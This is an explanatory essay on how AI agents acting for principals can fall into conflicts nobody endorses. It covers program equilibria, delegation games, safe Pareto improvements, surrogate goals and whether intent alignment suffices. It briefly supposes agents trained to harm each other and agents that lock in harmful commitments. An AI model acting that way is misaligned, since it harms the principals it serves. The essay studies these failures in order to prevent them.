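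Both owners would have preferred a binding agreement to share, so mutual withholding is unendorsed for both if something could have made that agreement binding. Whether anything could have done so here depends on how the developers built the agents.

### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose two owners each submit a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by replacing only her own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the players choose programs instead of actions.

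One simple program shares if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise withholds. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea to a 1984 paper by McAfee. The next table compares this copy-checker with two programs that ignore the other program's code.

| | B always shares | B always withholds | B checks for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
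| **A always withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A checks for a copy** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both programs are copy-checkers, their owners get 3 each. If A's owner replaced hers with any other program, B's would withhold and she would get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always withhold are still an equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. Reading code makes cooperation possible, but the owners could still get only 1 each.

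Against these three programs, a copy-checker never does worse than a program that always withholds. A's owner could therefore have chosen it without knowing what B's owner would do. (Somebody could spoil this by writing a program that shares only with programs that don't read its code, though it is hard to see why they would.)

Copy-checkers are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two firms with different developers would almost never submit identical code.

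*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem with agents that try to prove things about each other. These agents can cooperate with programs written differently from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues describe a later program of this type, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it.

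Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, as Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can find a similar proof. Their cooperation follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement. A short enough proof that both programs cooperate would make them both cooperate, because both would find it. The statement "both programs cooperate" therefore meets the theorem's condition, and the proof exists.

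A more natural approach is for each program to run the other to see what it does. But if both do this, each may wait forever for the other to finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) handles such cases by assuming either that every program stops or that a program that never stops counts as having made a default move, such as defecting.

Real AI agents will rarely see everything about each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that can only question each other from outside, or that know only that they belong to the same model family. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

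Inspection can deter cheating even when it is quite unreliable. Suppose B's owner replaces her copy-checker with a program that always withholds. A's agent notices with probability *q* and withholds too, but otherwise shares. B gets 1 if A's agent notices and 4 if it doesn't, or 4 − 3*q* on average. Honesty gives B 3, so cheating is worse when *q* is above one third. If each agent also wrongly rejects one honest partner in ten, honesty gives B only 2.8 on average, and A's agent must catch more than two cheats in five to make cheating worse.

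Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the best language models they tested could usually tell from a strategy's code whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. But those strategies were short programs written by people, and an agent that runs on a neural network has no comparably readable code. Reading an agent's code may also not reveal every fact that matters. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton observe that earlier work on conditional commitments helped with Prisoner's Dilemmas in which everyone knows the payoffs, but neglected private information. A's agent might know exactly how B's agent makes decisions and still not know what a lawsuit would cost firm B.

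### Designs that nobody can change later

Suppose both firms deploy agents whose code no outsider can read, and the chance to share research comes up five years later. By then it is too late to redesign the agents, and each agent's best option is to withhold its research. Each firm would approve of that choice if asked at the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 definition was meant to cover this kind of design mistake.

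In the Prisoner's Dilemma described so far, we can easily show that the owners made a mistake. A better program existed that was simple and carried no risk to use, and the idea behind it was decades old by 2022.

The mistake is less clear if readable agents are more expensive to build. Suppose making an agent readable costs its firm 0.5, and two readable agents will always share. The owners then face this choice when they commission their agents:

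| | B builds a readable agent | B builds an unreadable agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds a readable agent** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 1 |
| **A builds an unreadable agent** | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Building a readable agent is now a risk, worth taking for A's owner only if she thinks B's owner is at least 25 percent likely to build one too. If each owner thinks the other is less likely than that to build one, both build unreadable agents. Each can defend her own decision given what the other did, but neither approves of the pair of designs. So at the design stage too, owners can approve of their own moves without approving of the joint result.

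This gap is much easier to close than the original one. If A's owner knew that B's agent would be readable, she would want hers to be readable too. Neither owner has a reason to lie about her plans, because a firm with an unreadable agent gets 1 whatever the other firm builds. A phone call between the owners would probably have been enough to close the gap, so they have reason for regret if they never made one.

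Sometimes the owners would be right to build unreadable agents. Readability gains each firm at most 2 here, and it could lose a firm more than that, for instance by letting a rival steal trade secrets. In that case the owners would approve of both the move and the design, and be unhappy only about the result.

### The objection that nothing went wrong

A game theorist might object that withholding is the right move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that two agents who both make the right move have not failed. If they could have shared conditionally, they would have been playing a different game.

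Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) argue in a footnote to *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that if a model of the game already includes everything the agents can do to cooperate, then in a true Prisoner's Dilemma they can only defect. Agents that were better at cooperating would not have faced a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

The objection is right that each agent made the best move available, but the owners can still ask why their agents had to play that game. An engineer who builds two cars without brakes is responsible when they crash, even if both drivers steered as well as anyone could have.

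The objection is stronger when no better game was available. Suppose two agents meet once, unexpectedly, and no practical design would have let either of them verify or bind the other. Then whoever made each decision that led to the result would stand by it. The result is bad for both principals, but it seems wrong to call it "unendorsed".

Other people may also be glad that the agents failed to cooperate. If the two agents were setting prices instead of sharing research, both owners would regret a price war and wish they had built agents that could avoid it, but their customers would not regret it. The owners' answers are therefore evidence only of what the principals want.

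### Measuring control and cooperation separately

Sourbut and colleagues study these problems with a model they call a delegation game. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of the agents' actions gives a payoff to each agent and a possibly different payoff to each principal.

In the main example, two autonomous vehicles each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A vehicle gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The autobahn is better for each vehicle whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, for a total of 6 when they could have had 8. The passengers do even worse, with a total of 5 when they could have had 10. They lose out because the first vehicle doesn't share its passenger's preference for the beachfront, and because the vehicles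 don't take different roads.

Four measures, each from 0 to 1, distinguish these causes. The last column of the table gives their values for the two firms' agents when both withhold.

| Measure | What it compares | Both agents withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1 for each |
| **Individual capability** | What an agent gets with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | 1 for each |
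| **Collective alignment** | The agents' preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares about their total payoff | About 0.11 |
| **Collective capability** | The agents' total payoff with the total in their worst equilibrium and the best possible total | 0 |

Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change what it prefers, so Sourbut and colleagues first put everyone's payoffs on a common scale. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's payoffs and its principal's. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. (The figure of 0.11 uses the scale from their experiments.) They prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed.

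The two alignment measures describe the game, and the two capability measures describe how the agents play it. Collective capability doesn't depend on which mechanism the agents use to cooperate, such as reading each other's code, signing contracts, or following a shared custom.

#### Perfect control with a terrible result

Sourbut and colleagues use a family of games, including the two firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, to show that perfect control of each agent is not enough to secure a good outcome for everyone. Suppose mutual sharing paid each firm 99, mutual withholding paid each 1, and withholding alone paid 100 and left the other firm with 0. Each agent wants exactly what its owner wants and responds perfectly to the other. Both still withhold, because withholding pays 1 more whatever the other does, and each firm ends up with 98 less than if both had shared.

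The principals' welfare regret is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they got. To compare games of different sizes, Sourbut and colleagues divide this regret by the gap between two imaginary extremes, one where every principal gets her favourite outcome at once and one where every principal gets her least favourite. The result is 0.98 in this game and 0.5 in the original one. Their Lemma 2 shows that this ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1 even if the game has only one equilibrium and individual alignment and capability are both perfect.

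Giving the agents similar preferences doesn't solve the problem either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both would like the numbers to be high. But each does best by naming a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to say 2. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the range of possible numbers grows in games of this kind, collective alignment approaches 1 while the principals lose nearly everything they could have had.

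#### What the measures guarantee together

If individual and collective capability are both perfect, the agents get the highest total payoff available to them. If individual alignment is also perfect, then by Proposition 3 no other outcome would be better for one principal without being worse for another. The principals' total payoff can still be below the maximum.

For example, suppose agents A and B have to choose between project X, worth 10 to A's principal and nothing to B's, and project Y, worth 4 to B's principal and nothing to A's. Each agent prefers its own principal's project. But A scores X as 1 while B scores Y as 4, so the agents maximise their total score by choosing Y. The principals get 4 in total instead of 10. To rule this out, the conversion rate between an agent's payoffs and its principal's must be the same for every agent-principal pair.

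Theorem 1 combines these results into an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret. With capital *W* for the principals' average payoff and small *w* for the agents', it can be written as:

*W*<sub>max</sub> − *W* ≤ *M* + *r*[(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − CC)(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)] + *R*

*M* is the loss that misaligned agents could cause. It equals (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − IA<sub>i</sub>), where *n* is the number of principals, IA<sub>i</sub> is the alignment of agent *i*, *m*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of its principal's preferences, and *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure distance.

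The square brackets contain the agents' own losses. The agents' average payoff is *w*<sub>0</sub> in the worst equilibrium between perfectly rational agents, and *w*<sub>ε</sub> in the worst equilibrium between agents that make mistakes of a given size. The first part of the loss therefore comes from individual mistakes. The second part comes from failing to cooperate, and disappears when collective capability, CC, is 1. The number *r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and *R* corrects for conversion rates that differ between pairs.

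In the original research dilemma, the agents are aligned and make no mistakes, and their payoffs are the same as their owners'. *M* and *R* are 0, *r* is 1 and CC is 0, so the limit is 3 − 1 = 2. Each owner loses 2, which equals the limit, so the whole loss comes from the agents' failure to cooperate. In other games the limit may be well above the actual loss, since badly designed agents can reach good outcomes by chance.

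Sourbut and colleagues also generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and used 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the theorem's limit became less precise.

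These simulations provide little evidence about how real AI agents would behave, because the payoffs were random and the program picked outcomes that fitted a given level of capability instead of letting agents play. In a separate test, Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the measures from limited observations. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because estimating capability requires some idea of the outcomes agents could have reached but didn't.

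#### Total welfare and endorsement

Welfare regret can be low even when a principal doesn't endorse what happened. If A's agent shares and B's withholds, the firms' average payoff is 2, so regret is 1, compared with 2 when both withhold. But A's owner gets nothing and would rather both had withheld, while B's owner gets 4 and may be delighted.

High regret doesn't show that a conflict was unendorsed, either. An invasion may harm the neighbour far more than it benefits the invader, and the invader may still endorse it after years of reflection. The model also doesn't specify whether a principal's payoffs should reflect what she wants while she is angry or what she would want after thinking it over, so somebody has to decide that before calculating anything.

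### Agents that would cooperate if they expected it

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by defecting even if it is certain that the other will cooperate. The stag hunt is more forgiving. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. In the version given by the EA Foundation, the payoffs are:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
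| **Hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents hunt hares, each principal approves of her agent's move and dislikes the result, just as in the research dilemma. But here, each would have wanted her agent to hunt the stag if she had known that the other agent would. An agent should hunt the stag if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. To fix the problem, the agents only need a reason to expect cooperation, not the ability to punish each other or prove anything.

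Talking may not provide that reason. An agent that plans to hunt a hare gets 2 if the other hunts the stag and only 1 if it doesn't, so it wants the other to expect a joint hunt. An agent could therefore promise to cooperate whether or not it intended to. The owners choosing between readable and unreadable agents also face a kind of stag hunt, but a milder one, because neither gains by misleading the other.

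Agents can also fail to coordinate because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose the two firms want to license a new invention together for 100, and will end up in court if they can't agree on how to divide the income. A lawsuit is again worth 30 to each. Firm A paid for 60 percent of the research, and its agent follows the rule that partners should divide income in proportion to their investments. Firm B's agent follows the rule that they should divide it equally. Each agent rejects any division that breaks its rule, because an agent that accepted every plausible argument would be easy to exploit.

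Both rules are reasonable, and both firms would do better under either one than in court. A's rule would give them 60 and 40, and B's would give them 50 each. Each agent would reach a deal immediately with a copy of itself, so a developer who tested it only against copies would think it was very cooperative.

This lawsuit could still happen if the agents read each other's code, because each could know exactly which rule the other follows and still think it is the wrong one. The agents would need some way to deal with a reasonable opponent who disagrees. For instance, both could accept any rule on a list that their owners had approved, and toss a coin if they prefer different ones. A would then get 55 on average and B would get 45. B's agent might exploit this by always arguing for whichever rule on the list favours B, but the list would still ensure that A gets at least 50, which is much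 better than 30.

In the research dilemma, A's owner approved of her agent's move, but in the fairness dispute she would probably have wanted it to give way once it was clear that B's agent would not, since giving way would have left her with 50 rather than 30. She might still approve of a general policy of refusing unfair offers, but an agent that would rather go to court than accept an equal split seems to take that policy too far.

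### Many principals and one commons

The more principals there are, the harder it is for any one of them to affect the outcome. Suppose 100 owners share a fishery, and each has an AI agent that manages her fleet. Limiting a fleet's catch costs its owner 1 and adds 3 to the value of the fishery, which all 100 owners share equally. Each owner gains 2 if every agent limits its catch, and nothing if none does.

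An owner who dislikes the overfishing can order her own agent to stop. She gives up 1 and gets back 0.03, and each of the other owners also gains 0.03. The fish stocks will decline almost as fast as before. Like the owner of firm A, she has good reason to approve of what her agent does, to reject the overall result, and to wish that all the agents were designed differently.

But it is harder to say which design would be better. If *k* fleets limit their catch, each of their owners gains 0.03*k* − 1, which is positive when *k* is at least 34. The owners could build agents that limit their catch only if enough others do. If each agent requires all 100 to take part, no owner can gain by staying out, because she would lose the gain of 2 that she gets when everyone takes part. But then one faulty agent, or one owner who refuses out of spite, would ruin the agreement for everyone.

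Requiring only 90 fleets to take part would protect the agreement against up to ten such failures, but it would also let ten owners free ride. When exactly 90 fleets take part, their owners gain 1.7 each, while the other ten owners gain 2.7 each. Every owner would like to be one of the ten, and if more than ten hold out, the agreement collapses. In the original patent dispute, both agents similarly demanded 60 and expected the other to back down. So even owners who could redesign every agent would have to choose between an agreement that is easy to break and one that gives owners a reason to hold out.

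The Center on Long-Term Risk's introductory definition also works poorly when there are many principals, because it counts a conflict as unendorsed only if none of them would endorse the decisions behind it. Suppose each owner has an independent 1 percent chance of wanting the fishery to collapse, perhaps because she has invested in fish farms. The chance that no owner wants this is 98 percent with two owners, but only about 37 percent with 100. With 100 owners, the collapse would therefore usually not count as unendorsed, even though nearly all of them would reject it. And unless the other owners' agents required everyone to take part in limiting the catch, the one owner who wanted the collapse would have contributed almost nothing to it.

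## Changes to instructions that every principal would accept in advance

Most owners in the research dilemma and the fishery would have given their agents different instructions if someone had proposed them in time. This suggests a practical test. A conflict is unendorsed if the principals could have prevented it or made it less destructive by changing their agents' instructions beforehand, and all of them would have accepted the change.

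Take the patent lawsuit in which both agents committed to demanding 60. Suppose that, a week earlier, someone had offered both owners an extra clause telling the agents to settle any impasse by drawing lots for the patent, with the same odds each firm would have had in court. Both owners would have signed, because an even lottery is worth 50 to each firm and the lawsuit was worth only 30. The lawsuit was therefore unendorsed.

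The test involves putting a specific proposal to the principals on a specific date, which is easier than imagining everything they might conclude on reflection. It still requires some reflection, because an owner who is furious that week might refuse a clause she would accept a month later.

### Why the owners might refuse an even split

An even split is also worth 50 to each firm and seems simpler than a lottery, but both owners might reject it. Suppose each owner tells her agent to demand 60 and expects the other agent to give way nine times in ten. She then expects 57 on average (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30), so she turns down a certain 50. Each owner can keep her expectation, even though the two can't both be right.

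*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes two more obstacles to agreeing on a fixed outcome. The owners may have no idea how their agents would bargain, so they can't tell whether an offer is an improvement. An owner also has a reason to claim that she expects to win, whatever she believes.

The lottery clause avoids these obstacles because it changes only what happens when both agents demand 60. With the clause, an owner who expected 57 now expects 59, and one who feared that a lawsuit was almost certain expects a larger gain. Neither has to reveal or defend her forecast.

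### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. The term comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They write Γ for the original game, Γ<sup>s</sup> for the game that the principals tell their agents to play instead, and Π for the outcome the agents reach. Γ<sup>s</sup> is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every principal,

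*u*(Π(Γ<sup>s</sup>)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. If both countries have armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
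| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same except that two conflicting demands give each country 1 instead of leading to war. But if only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Both commissions therefore always arm.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the countries tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to score conflicting demands as −3 for each country, as if the demands had led to war. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too, because it would otherwise risk an invasion.

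The commissions now face the same four pairs of scores as in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. If Aliceland's commission would have demanded the desert and Bobbesia's would have refrained, they will still do so, and the countries will still get 2 and 0. The same holds for the other two peaceful outcomes. If both commissions would have made demands, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, even though the commissions' score sheets still show −3.

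So neither country can lose by the change, and nobody needs to predict what the commissions will do. The countries also don't need to agree on who deserves the desert, because whichever country would have got it peacefully still gets it.

The argument assumes that the agents never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer think both assumptions are fairly undemanding, but they acknowledge that the first becomes implausible if the agents can make further commitments of their own. The second could fail if the labels on the options affect how the agents play. A commission that is cautious about sending soldiers might be bolder about sending an ambassador, even with the same score sheet.

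### The lottery clause

The patent owners can use the same method. Their agents still choose between 40 and 60, but the firms no longer go to court if both choose 60.

| Agents' demands | Scores the agents use | What the firms get |
|---|---|---|
| **Both 40** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **A 60, B 40** | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| **A 40, B 60** | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| **Both 60** | 30, 30 | 50, 50 on average, by lottery |

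The agents have to bargain as if an impasse were still worth only 30. If they valued the lottery at its true worth of 50, demanding 60 would be better by 10 whatever the other agent did, so both would always demand 60 and every negotiation would end in a lottery. An owner whose opponent would have backed down would then get 50 instead of 60, so the clause would no longer be safe for her.

Whether both firms gain from a lottery also depends on its odds. If firm A would win in court seven times out of ten, a lawsuit is worth 50 to A and 10 to B. A lottery at those odds is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, so each gains 20. A fair coin toss would be worth 50 to A, which is no better than suing.

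The lottery is an improvement on average, but a firm that would have won in court might lose the draw and get 0 instead of 80. In a variant that the Center on Long-Term Risk calls simulated conflict, the agents honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The simulation must be very good to pick the side that would really have won, but if it does, the winner gets 100 instead of 80 and the loser gets 0 instead of −20, so neither has reason to regret the arrangement afterwards.

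### Surrogate goals

A principal can sometimes make conflict less harmful by changing only her own agent. She can give it a surrogate goal, an additional goal that she doesn't share, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of anything she values. Clifton's example is an agent that treats a threat to simulate clouds like a threat against its overseer's real values.

In the earlier boycott example, firm A demanded 80 and threatened a boycott that would leave both firms with −50 rather than 50. Suppose A's agent could instead threaten to spend 99 on simulating clouds. B's owner designs her agent to give in to this threat nine times in ten, as often as it gives in to the boycott threat.

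| | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens a boycott** | 67 | 13 |
| **A threatens to simulate clouds** | 67.1 | 23 |

A slightly prefers to threaten the clouds, because it loses 99 instead of 100 if it carries out that threat. B gains much more, because simulated clouds don't hurt it.

Carrying out the harmless threat must still cause A a large loss. If A lost only 10 by simulating clouds, it would expect to gain by threatening whenever it thought B was more than 25 percent likely to give in, compared with 77 percent for the boycott. B would then face many more threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the target should therefore be as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to a real one that would cause the threatener about the same loss.

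A also has to believe that B's agent will give in as often. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. If B's owner set her bargaining policy already knowing that only clouds were at risk, she would have little reason to concede anything, so A would do better to threaten the boycott.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give two reasons why a principal who can commit when others can't should choose a safe Pareto improvement over committing to a greedy demand. The others may retaliate against a commitment that leaves them worse off, and a reputation for accepting safe Pareto improvements should be useful.

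### Conditional disclosure

Some lawsuits happen because one side can't prove what litigation would cost it. Even when a side can prove such a thing, doing so may reveal information that its opponent could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a strong country that could avoid a war by letting in a rival's inspectors, who would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The rival would risk a surprise attack only if it knew which site to target. The strong country may therefore prefer war to inspection.

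In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each agent reveals its information only to agents that are committed to revealing theirs and to carrying out an agreed settlement. If any agent deviates, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. The strong country could then reveal everything to a rival that had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

They prove that such agents can reach any feasible settlement in equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it. The theorem doesn't determine which settlement the agents will choose, so they could still fight over that. Disclosure isn't always a safe Pareto improvement, because it can hurt a firm that would otherwise have received a cautious offer.

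If copies of the agents inspect each other, as Clifton suggests, they could leak secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton would keep the copies in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the agents have not agreed to disclose. Each side would still need evidence that the other agent runs the same code outside the box.

The three changes require different kinds of trust:

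| Change | What has to be binding | What the other side has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Lottery clause** | The loser gives up the prize | The odds, and that the other agent still bargains as if it faced a lawsuit |
| **Surrogate goal** | The agent keeps its new goal | That it gives in to harmless threats as often as to real ones |
| **Conditional disclosure** | The settlement, and a promise not to misuse the information | That the information is true, and that the agent will do what its code specifies |

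DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that no existing institution or AI system had the transparency and commitment abilities their scheme required. Two firms could probably carry out most of the lottery clause with an ordinary contract and a deposit, but they would still need a way to verify how each other's agent bargains. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a weaker requirement, in which others can verify a commitment only after the fact.

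### Why principals might not adopt these changes

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The center expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. Even if a change would make everyone better off, each party may have a reason to refuse it.

The main concern is that making conflict less destructive encourages harsher demands. Suppose two states equally share a province worth 100, and one would win a war for it six times in ten. War is worth 40 to that state (60 less the 20 it would lose by fighting), so it is content with its 50. If the states agree to replace any war with a lottery at the same odds, the stronger state can expect 60 from starting a dispute. The weaker state's expected share would fall from 50 to 40, so it has good reason to reject the lottery in advance.

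To accept such a change, a principal therefore needs some assurance about the other side's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two versions:

- Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

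An agent can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Suppose most of firm A's rivals have signed the lottery clause, so A's owner tells her agent to demand 60 from everyone, signers and non-signers alike. She would have demanded only 40 if she had known that firm B would not sign. If B also demands 60, the two firms end up in court because A was relying on a clause that didn't cover B. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether the second requirement is necessary.

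Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain as usual but propose a less destructive outcome if they reach an impasse. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the results, under certain conditions each agent prefers to use the same improvement, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others.

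The conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently, be able to verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, and not expect those who refuse the improvement to bargain harder against those who accept it. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out which of these conditions are necessary. It has also found that one of the proposed algorithms offers a fallback so freely that others could exploit it.

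#### Commitments made too early

Early commitments can rule out an improvement that everyone would later want. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve a change, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have added an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available.

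Two agents can also rush into incompatible demands, as the patent agents did. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two conflict, but an agent known to back down gives others a reason to demand more. *Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, during which each party can see what the others have decided and withdraw its own commitment. Something would have to enforce the delay, and an agent that could bind itself sooner might be tempted to do so.

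The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for cases where current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or make clear mistakes when reasoning about these improvements. It also wants to compile a checklist of warning signs for developers and to measure how well models can help with the research. Its staff have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject.

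One could object that any AI capable of causing a catastrophic war could also work out how to avoid one. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that a less capable system, or a person, might already have made the wrong commitment by then. This is plausible, but we don't know how likely it is, and the Center is unsure how much we can learn about later models from current ones.

### When a principal refuses

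A principal may refuse a safe change because she wants the conflict. Each of the very spiteful patent owners described earlier values a lawsuit at −30 and a lottery at −50, because the lottery leaves the other firm richer. Both would therefore refuse the lottery. If they would still refuse it on reflection, that is good evidence that they chose the lawsuit, though it isn't conclusive, since both would accept a clause that let the patent lapse.

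But a principal can also refuse for strategic reasons. Firm A's owner might prefer a lottery to a lawsuit and still reject the clause, because she expects firm B to demand more once the clause is in place. If a lawsuit follows, she will regret it. To find out whether she chose it, we should ask whether she would have accepted the clause with a guarantee that B's demands would stay the same. If she would have, and someone could have provided the guarantee, the lawsuit was unendorsed. If nobody could have provided it, she reasonably accepted the risk of a lawsuit she didn't want.

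She might also refuse because she is holding out for a better change. Suppose she proposes that an impasse should give A 60 and B 40, and B's owner proposes the reverse. Both proposals are better for both firms than a lawsuit, but each owner rejects the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can avoid this problem by accepting whichever improvement the other side insists on. That would give A at least 40, but if B knew A's policy, it could propose 69 for itself and leave A with 31.

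The lawsuit between these two owners is unendorsed, because each would have accepted the other's proposal if the only alternative had been to leave the instructions unchanged. The test should compare each proposal with that alternative. A principal's refusal during negotiations is weaker evidence, since she may only have been trying to get better terms.

The test can also classify a war as unendorsed when one side is clearly the aggressor. In the earlier example, an invader that cared only about territory would win nine times in ten, and war was worth 70 to it and −10 to its neighbour. A lottery at the same odds is worth 90 to the invader and 10 to the neighbour, so both would accept it if war were otherwise certain. But the invader still chose to take the province by force, and the lottery would only have spared both sides the destruction, which it hadn't chosen.

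### Principals who never met

Two owners might learn of each other's existence only when their agents are already in court. Better instructions may still have been available to them. Each could have included a clause that takes effect if the other side's agent has a compatible one. The owners would not have needed to meet, but they would have needed a common standard for recognizing compatible clauses. Otherwise their agents could fail in the same way as programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, which reject equivalent code that is written differently.

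If no standard existed, the owners could not have made the change themselves, but the company that sold them their agents might have been able to. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who decides which game Alice and Bob will play. In some cases, the outsider can tell that one game is better for both of them without predicting how they would play either game. A marketplace where AI agents negotiate could likewise adopt the lottery clause for all its users. If it didn't, and both owners would have accepted the clause, the lawsuit was unendorsed. The marketplace could have prevented it, even though the owners could not.

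Sometimes nobody could have made the change, for example when two states' agents meet unexpectedly and have no shared developer or standard. A war between them then doesn't meet the test for unendorsed conflict, even if both states would have accepted a safe Pareto improvement, but that doesn't mean anyone chose it.

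## What intent alignment can and cannot be blamed for

When AI agents start a fight that none of their principals wanted, bad alignment is sometimes to blame, but not always. If training gave the two patent agents a desire to harm each other, neither was trying to do what its owner wanted. But the agents that each demanded 60 were trying to do what their owners wanted, and they still ended up in court.

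The argument that loyal agents can cause unendorsed conflict has four premises:

1. An agent is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants.
2. An agent that is trying can still fail, because it bargains badly or has the wrong idea of what its principal wants.
3. When agents with different principals deal with each other, such failures can lead to conflicts that every principal would reject on reflection.
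4. Asking the principals first would prevent some of these conflicts, but not all of them.

If all four are true, intent alignment isn't enough to prevent unendorsed conflict. The first two follow from Christiano's definition, which leaves out knowledge and ability. The patent lawsuit is an example of the third.

The Center on Long-Term Risk defends the stronger conclusion that intent alignment isn't sufficient even when combined with the capabilities that intent-aligned systems are very likely to have. For this to be true, someone would have to be reasonably likely to build a loyal agent that bargains foolishly and put it in charge of something important. If developers who can make an agent loyal can nearly always make it a good negotiator too, the four premises may be true but hardly matter.

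### The fault tree

The Center's third post from 2022 presents the argument as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident. It starts from AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's division of the alignment problem, in which an AI system does nothing harmful if it is intent-aligned and also performs well by its own lights once it is in use. Unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned agents then requires two failures at once:

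- An agent lacks some cooperative capability, or misunderstands what its principal wants in dealings with others.
- Consulting the principal doesn't prevent the conflict.

A cooperative capability helps an agent avoid conflicts that are bad by its own standards. For example, the agent may be able to prove what a lawsuit would cost its firm, or to avoid making a demand that will clash with someone else's. An agent can also misunderstand how bad its principal would find a particular conflict, or how she would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. It might know exactly what a lawsuit is worth to firm A's owner and still not know whether she would want it to commit early or wait.

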